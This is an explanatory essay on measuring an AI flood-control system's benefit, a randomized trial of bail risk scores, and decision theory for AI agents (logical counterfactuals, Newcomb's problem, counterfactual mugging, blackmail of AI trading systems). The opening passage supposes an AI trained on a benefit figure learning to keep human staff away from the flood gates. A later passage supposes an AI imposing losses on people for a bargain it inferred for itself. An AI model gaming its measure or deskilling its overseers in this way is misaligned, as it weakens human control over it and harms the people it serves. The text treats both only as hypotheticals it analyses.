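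The figure of 30 is a bad measure of success because it rises when the staff get worse. If losses without the AI rose to 60, the measured benefit would be 50, even though losses with the AI would still be 10. A developer paid according to this figure would profit from keeping the staff away from the gates, and an AI trained to maximise it could learn to keep them away without anyone intending it. Comparing the AI with staff who never had it removes that incentive.

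However, neither measure rewards the AI for keeping people in practice. Suppose that letting the staff run the gates on mild days raises losses under the AI from 10 to 11 but keeps losses under the staff alone at 22 instead of 40. The benefit falls from 30 to 11 on the first measure and from 10 to 9 on the second. But if the AI is out of action for a fraction *q* of the time, expected losses are 10(1 − *q*) + 40*q* without the practice and 11(1 − *q*) + 22*q* with it. The practice therefore lowers expected losses if *q* is above 1/19, or about 5 per cent. To value the practice properly, the council has to include losses during the AI's failures in the AI's record.

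The council can estimate the losses under today's staff by having them take over from the AI in an exercise. It can't run that exercise with the staff the town would have had without the AI. Over ten years, that town might have hired different people or raised the embankment, and the more time has passed since the AI was adopted, the less we know about what would have happened without it. So the baseline that is harder to manipulate is also harder to measure. The best evidence would come from similar towns that never adopted the system, preferably because a lottery had decided which towns got it.

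### Judges with and without a risk score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers ran a randomized trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone is arrested there, a judge (officially a court commissioner) either releases him on his signature or sets cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses his age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The court showed this advice to the judge in a random half of hearings. These formulas are far simpler than a modern AI system, but the trial allows a rare comparison of people alone, people with advice, and the advice alone.

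*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Advice was bail, judge chose release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice was release, judge chose bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both favoured bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

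The judges agreed with the advice in about 70 per cent of cases when they did not see it and about 76 per cent when they did. To find out whether seeing the advice improved their decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and setting bail for someone who would have committed no crime if released. Nobody can directly observe the second kind.

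Random assignment solves this problem because the proportion of people who would commit no crime if released should be the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each half. Judges deciding alone release 560 people who commit no crime, and judges who see the advice release 570. Then 10 fewer people must have faced needless bail in the half with advice, even though we don't know how many did in either half. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error.

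No court let the formula decide by itself, so researchers could only put limits on how well it would have done. Where the formula and the judge agree, they make the same errors. Where the judge released someone against the formula's advice, we can see what that person did next. We don't know what would have happened if the judge had released the 9.4 per cent of people for whom he set bail against the formula's advice. Even if none of them would have committed a crime, the formula could still have done worse than the judge. For illustration, if three-quarters of the 20.7 per cent whom the judge released against the advice committed no crime, the formula would have imposed needless bail on 15.5 per cent whom the judge spared, and would have spared at most 9.4 per cent on whom the judge imposed it.

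The actual limits showed that the formula alone would have set needless bail more often than the judges, but not that it would have released fewer people who went on to commit crimes. Which is better overall depends on how we weigh the two errors. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judges if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the data do not show which is better. A longer preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), puts the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the judges, but it is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

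Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The advice changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, judges released 45 per cent on their signature when they saw the advice and 58 per cent when they didn't. But 28 per cent of people committed new crimes in the half with the advice and 27 per cent in the half without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Danser and colleagues suspect that the formula predicted behaviour poorly and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave if released on their signature but not if given bail. This also limits what we can learn from the errors that Ben-Michael and colleagues count, because they treat bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime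 if released on his signature, even if he would commit the same crime after paying bail.

In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) took as their baseline the period just before a large Texas county introduced a risk score. Afterwards, release without money bail rose by 6.5 per cent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. This kind of baseline works best over short periods, when little else has had time to change. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

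The Dane County trial measured "people alone" using judges who saw the advice in their other cases. If the judges had learned from the advice or begun to rely on it, their unaided decisions would have changed too. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice in one case did not affect the next, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible. Even so, the judges in their baseline are more like the flood staff who already work with an AI than the staff who never had one. To learn how judges would decide if they had never seen a risk score, researchers would have to randomise whole courts and follow them for years.

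## Agents that know their own program

An AI system that chooses between options has to work out what would happen if it took each one. Suppose a town runs its flood gates with a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same readings. Tonight's readings produce "shut". This is a mathematical fact about the program, like 7 + 5 = 12, and anyone with the code and the readings can prove it. To work out what would happen if the program output "open" on those readings, we have to suppose that this fact is false.

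A logical counterfactual supposes that a fixed computation has an output which it provably does not have. Neither Lewis nor Dorr asks us to suppose this. On Lewis's account, a small miracle in a circuit could open the gates, but the program would still be one that outputs "shut", and the machine would have malfunctioned. On Dorr's account, a slightly different past could have given the machine other readings or other code, but that would have been a different computation. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that defining exactly what makes a decision good requires a theory of logical counterfactuals, and that no satisfactory theory exists.

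Lewis's rule does not help, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. It implies that if the program had output "open", the town would have stayed dry, and also that the town would have flooded. Yet some impossible suppositions seem to have definite consequences. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that if P were equal to NP, the encryption used on the Internet would fail, and that this would still seem true after someone proved that P ≠ NP.

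Conditional probabilities also cause problems. If the agent is certain that it will shut the gates, the probability of a flood given that it opens them is undefined. Making the agent slightly uncertain defines the probability, but the result can still be misleading. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent will take the best action only if a cosmic ray disturbs its hardware. Given that it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset, so the action looks worse than it is.

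### Copies and predictors

Engineers can usually avoid the problem by treating the program's output as a variable they can set freely. This stops working if something else in the world depends on the same computation.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a deterministic program receive identical inputs and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own payoff. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, an agent should treat the probability *p* that its twin cooperates as unaffected by its own choice. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and each gets 1.

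But the calculation gives weight to impossible cases in which the copies act differently. If we compare only the possible cases, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Many decision theorists still think the agent should defect, since its choice has no effect on its twin. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who could alter one copy after the copying should make it defect, but they think a programmer writing the code for both should make them cooperate.

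Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copies don't match perfectly. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, whatever the agent chooses. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*q*, and defecting has *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating does better if *q* is above 3/4. An AI system could face such a dilemma with its own programmers. If they can predict its choice with 90 per cent accuracy and cooperate only when they expect it to cooperate, its expected payoff is 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

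Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor uses the agent's own program. Yesterday the predictor ran that program on a description of the two boxes and put $1 million in the opaque box only if the program chose that box alone. Today the agent runs the same program on the same description, so it cannot take both boxes and find the $1 million, although causal decision theory gives weight to that combination.

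Some people conclude that such an agent can control the past. Suppose the predictor printed yesterday's result and sealed it in an envelope. Whatever the agent chooses today, the envelope will turn out to contain that choice. The agent cannot change the printed result from one choice to another, but in a deterministic world it cannot change the future in that way either, because there was only ever going to be one future. We still say the agent controls whether the gates open, so perhaps it controls the printed result in the same sense, without causing it.

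A causal decision theorist can reply that today's output causes the gates to open but did not cause yesterday's printing. The two copies are like the counterparts in Dorr's mirror-symmetric universe, who always move together although neither affects the other. This is a good reason not to call the relation between the copies causal, but it does not justify giving weight to impossible combinations. To choose well, the agent needs to know what else would be different if its program had a different output.

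### Putting the program in a graph

Anna Salamon, in *Decision theory*, distinguishes three places where we could intervene in a causal graph of Newcomb's problem:

- *The action.* The predictor's decision stays the same, so the agent should take both boxes. This is causal decision theory.
- *The agent's physical workings.* If the predictor scanned these workings, changing them also changes her prediction, so the agent should take one box.
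- *The output of the agent's algorithm.* The prediction depends on this output too, so the agent should again take one box.

Intervening on an agent's circuits and intervening on its algorithm lead to different choices in the twin dilemma. If we intervene on one twin's circuits, the other twin's choice stays the same, because neither twin's circuits affect the other's, so the agent should defect. If we intervene on the algorithm that both twins run, both choices change, so the agent should cooperate.

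In their first attempt to formalise logical counterfactuals, Soares and Fallenstein give the agent's algorithm its own node in a graph, with arrows to everything that depends on the algorithm's output. The agent sets this node to each possible output in turn, works out the consequences, and picks the output with the best ones.

The attempt fails because nobody knows how to draw the graph. A physical description of the world is in terms of transistors or molecules, and somebody has to work out which of them are running the agent's algorithm. The other player might run it in a different programming language, or in code deliberately made hard to read. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The opponent's node needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance, so a search for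 exact copies of the algorithm would miss it.

Even with a graph, we would need a rule for how a change in one mathematical fact affects others. For example, one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and another computes 10 × 11 ÷ 2. Both output 55. If the first had output 56, would the second have too? Their outputs always match, but neither program refers to the other. The same difficulty arises when one agent bases its decision on an imperfect model of another.

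### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt avoids the graph. It treats the whole environment as a program *E*, which contains the agent's program *A* and computes the outcome. To find the best action, we do the following:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome *o* in turn, go through the possible actions. For each action *a*, check whether the axioms of arithmetic prove "if *A* outputs *a*, then *E* outputs *o*".
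3. Choose the first action for which there is such a proof.

In the twin dilemma, the highest payoff is 3, but neither action leads to it because the other twin always does the same. The next highest is 2, and the agent cooperates because there is a proof that cooperating leads to it. Nobody has to find the agent's copies beforehand, because the proof covers them wherever they are.

No computer could carry out this procedure in full, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical method. More seriously, the procedure can give the wrong answer. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and we want the best action for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove in arithmetic that the program does not output Medium. Anything follows from a contradiction,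 so we can also prove "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If we check Medium before High, we wrongly conclude that Medium is best.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this does not happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If one could prove in arithmetic that the agent never takes some action, one could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another that it had already proved leads to the best outcome.

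With a different search, an agent can choose badly even when it reasons about its own actions. Suppose it can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of each option's payoff, then takes the option with the larger one. Let *S* be the statement "if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent finds a proof of *S* first, it takes the $5. *S* is then true, because the agent does get $5, and the part about the $10 is true because an "if … then" statement in logic is true whenever its "if" part is false.

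Löb's theorem shows how such a proof can exist. If a system of axioms proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it proves the statement. A proof of *S* would make the agent take the $5, which would make *S* true. So, depending on how the search works, the agent can find a valid proof of *S* and reject the $10 because of it. The agent's mistake is to read *S* as a claim about what would happen if it took the $10. One remedy is a rule that the agent must immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If the axioms are sound, the agent can then never find a proof that it will not take an action, and the argument for *S* fails.

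Reliable proofs do not guarantee a good result either. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it gets less than it would have if it had been worse at prediction.

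The procedure also needs a proof of one definite outcome, so it cannot handle an environment that involves chance. If we replace the proofs with probabilities, we again have to say what is likely given something provably false.

### Avoiding impossible suppositions

One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the program had output something else. Until the agent finishes calculating, it does not know what it will do, so it can treat several actions as possible and work out what follows from each. Afterwards, only one remains possible. But investigators with a faster computer might prove what the agent will output before it finishes, and they would then have no alternatives to compare. Two people could disagree about whether the agent chose well simply because one of them had calculated more. The proof of *S* also remains a problem, because this view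 gives no other reading of the "if".

Another option is to suppose that the agent had different code. If it had opened the gates, its programmers would have written a program that opens gates in response to these readings. This involves no contradiction, but it can mislead the agent. Suppose an agent has learned from experience that the left path pays $10 and the right path pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine programmers who wrote code that goes right despite that experience. If it concludes that they would have done so mainly in a world where the right path pays $100, it goes right and gets $5. Backtracking had the same fault in the model of the flooded town, where open gates without a warning suggested a calm night.

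In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that impossible suppositions are needed less often than they seem. He discusses functional decision theory, which recommends whatever act would have the best expected results if the agent's decision algorithm recommended it. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean the particular function the agent actually uses, or whichever function the agent happens to use. On the second reading, the algorithm could have recommended something else because the agent could have used a different function, just as the number of planets could have been nine even though the number eight could not have been.

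Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough for people, who rarely know exactly how they make decisions. But an AI system that can read its own source code may be certain which function it uses, and certain that it would still use that function no matter what it recommended. In that case, the second reading is not enough, and the system needs logical counterfactuals.

For these cases, philosophers have proposed adding impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking, or adding mathematical facts to causal graphs. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that supposing the impossible may break the rules of probability. If we suppose that A and not-A are both true, each seems to have probability 1, but their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the theorist and the agent can mean different things by "not". In the agent's supposition, "not" may have an unusual meaning that allows A and "not A" to both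 be true. The theorist, who uses "not" in the ordinary way, still gives probability 0 to A being both true and not true.

Kocurek also suggests that we can reason about an impossible supposition by reinterpreting its words so that it would be true. This removes the threat of incoherence, but a great many interpretations are possible, and he accepts that context has to determine which ones are reasonable. An agent that wants to know whether its twin would also have cooperated still needs a reason to choose an interpretation that changes both outputs.

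### Paying for something that did not happen

Functional decision theory can require an agent to ignore what it sees. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the agent can see the $1 million in one of them. Causal and evidential decision theorists would take both boxes. Under functional decision theory, the agent should leave the $1,000, because if its algorithm recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have left the million-dollar box empty.

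Vladimir Nesov described a harder case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor tells you that she has tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails. She asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, she would have given you $10,000, but only if she had predicted that you would pay on tails. You did not know about the arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet her again.

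Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so you cannot console yourself with the thought that another version of you is getting the money in some other branch of the universe. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory advise refusing. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, advises paying. It tells an agent to choose the best policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and then to follow it.

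### Choosing policies in advance

Anyone who knew about the arrangement before the toss would want to commit to paying. She might sign a contract under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused. Supporters of paying ask why she should need the contract if she can simply do what she would have committed to doing.

Soares and Fallenstein support this with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict an AI trading system has written a virus that would cost him and the system at least $150 million each. He can release it in a dormant state and demand $100 million to stop it from activating, but he will do this only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once he has released the virus, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a system that follows causal decision theory would pay. The researcher therefore blackmails such systems and leaves alone those that would refuse.

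Choosing a policy also protects against a trick that works on evidential decision theorists. There is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the trading system $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal sends a message asking for $100 million if either there is a scandal or the system will pay on receiving the message, but not both. Given the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, whereas a policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

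A system that follows causal decision theory has a reason to change its own program if it expects blackmail. Similarly, an agent that is about to be copied should first make itself cooperate with its copy, since this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. Once it has been copied, it no longer has a causal reason to do so. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that such systems would not correct all their own mistakes. If a blackmailer had already used the original code to predict the system, the system would treat that prediction as something it cannot influence and would still pay.

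Choosing in advance looks better in the blackmail cases than in the mugging. A reliable predictor never threatens a system that would certainly refuse, so the system loses nothing by having that policy. In the mugging, someone who follows the best policy loses $100 half the time.

A variation removes this difference. Suppose the predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. If you always pay, you end up $9,900 richer either way, and if you always refuse, you get nothing. You still pay the $100 after the coin has landed, although the $10,000 depends only on what you would have done if it had landed the other way.

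A comment on Nesov's post gives a more familiar case. Your friend Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a lottery while you are out. It costs $100, the prize is $10,000, and the ticket loses. Several people thought you should pay Bob back, since you would have wanted him to buy it. Others replied that you have reasons to repay a friend, for example that you may want his help in future, which do not apply to a stranger you will never see again.

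Another comment describes a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If you have a probability *r* of meeting her and 1 − *r* of meeting the first, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth 10,000*r*. Paying is the better policy only if *r* is below about 33 per cent. One reply is that you can ignore the second predictor because you have met the first, but the case for paying the $100 depended on choosing a policy without using what you have observed.

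If you choose policies in advance, you therefore have to decide which moment to choose from. Just before the toss, you did not know about the arrangement. If you imagine knowing about it but not the result, you are relying on a state of knowledge you never had. If you go back to a time before you had any evidence that such predictors exist, you may have no reason to expect the first more than the second. Updateless decision theory needs starting probabilities for all these possibilities, and its answer can depend on them more than on anything you know now.

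Suppose two towns have AI systems that act on their behalf and can read each other's code, and a storm is equally likely to hit either town. The system in the town that escapes can save the other by flooding some of its own town's fields, but it will do so only if it predicts that the other system would have done the same in its place. Before the storm, both towns benefit from this policy. Afterwards, farmers in the spared town lose their crops in return for protection they turned out not to need. Their loss is easier to justify if the towns agreed on the policy and the probabilities beforehand. An AI system that inferred such a bargain for itself could impose losses on people in return for imagined benefits.

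### When the coin is a mathematical fact

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. The predictor asks you for $100 because the digit is even. She would have paid you $10,000 if it had been odd, provided that you would have paid her if it was even. Her offer now depends on something impossible, because that digit of pi could not have been odd.

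If the digit is in fact odd, she has to work out what you would do if it were even. Nesov describes how she could do this for a simple program that computes the digit and then uses the result to decide whether to pay. She replaces the result with "even" and runs the rest, just as we can change a reading in the flood program and see what it outputs. The altered program contains no contradiction.

Counterfactuals about a mathematical fact are harder to define when the fact affects more of the agent's program. One commenter asked what an agent would do if 1 were even, and argued that there is no objective answer because the result would depend on how the predictor had chosen to alter the code. A comment on *should logical probabilities be updateless too* raises another objection, for the case where the predictor asks what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. An agent that checked the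 digit for itself would find that it was odd, so it is unclear what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. The problem is well defined if the predictor only asks what the agent would do if somebody *told* it that the digit was even.

The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. In its example, an AI has to write a successor that will face the mugging based on the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute the digit, but its successor can. Deciding whether the successor should pay is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI thinks odd and even are equally likely, it should accept the bet, so it should write a successor that pays.

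The successor may find "the digit is even" as obvious as "1 = 1". *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the resulting conflict. It seems that an agent that can't compute the digit should pay and that an agent that finds the answer obvious should refuse, but the first agent would still want to build the second to pay.

One possible compromise is for an agent to choose its policy using everything it has computed but none of its observations. It then pays when the coin is physical and refuses once it has worked out the digit. It never accepts a bet that it has calculated it cannot win, but its less capable predecessor would still have paid to prevent it from refusing.
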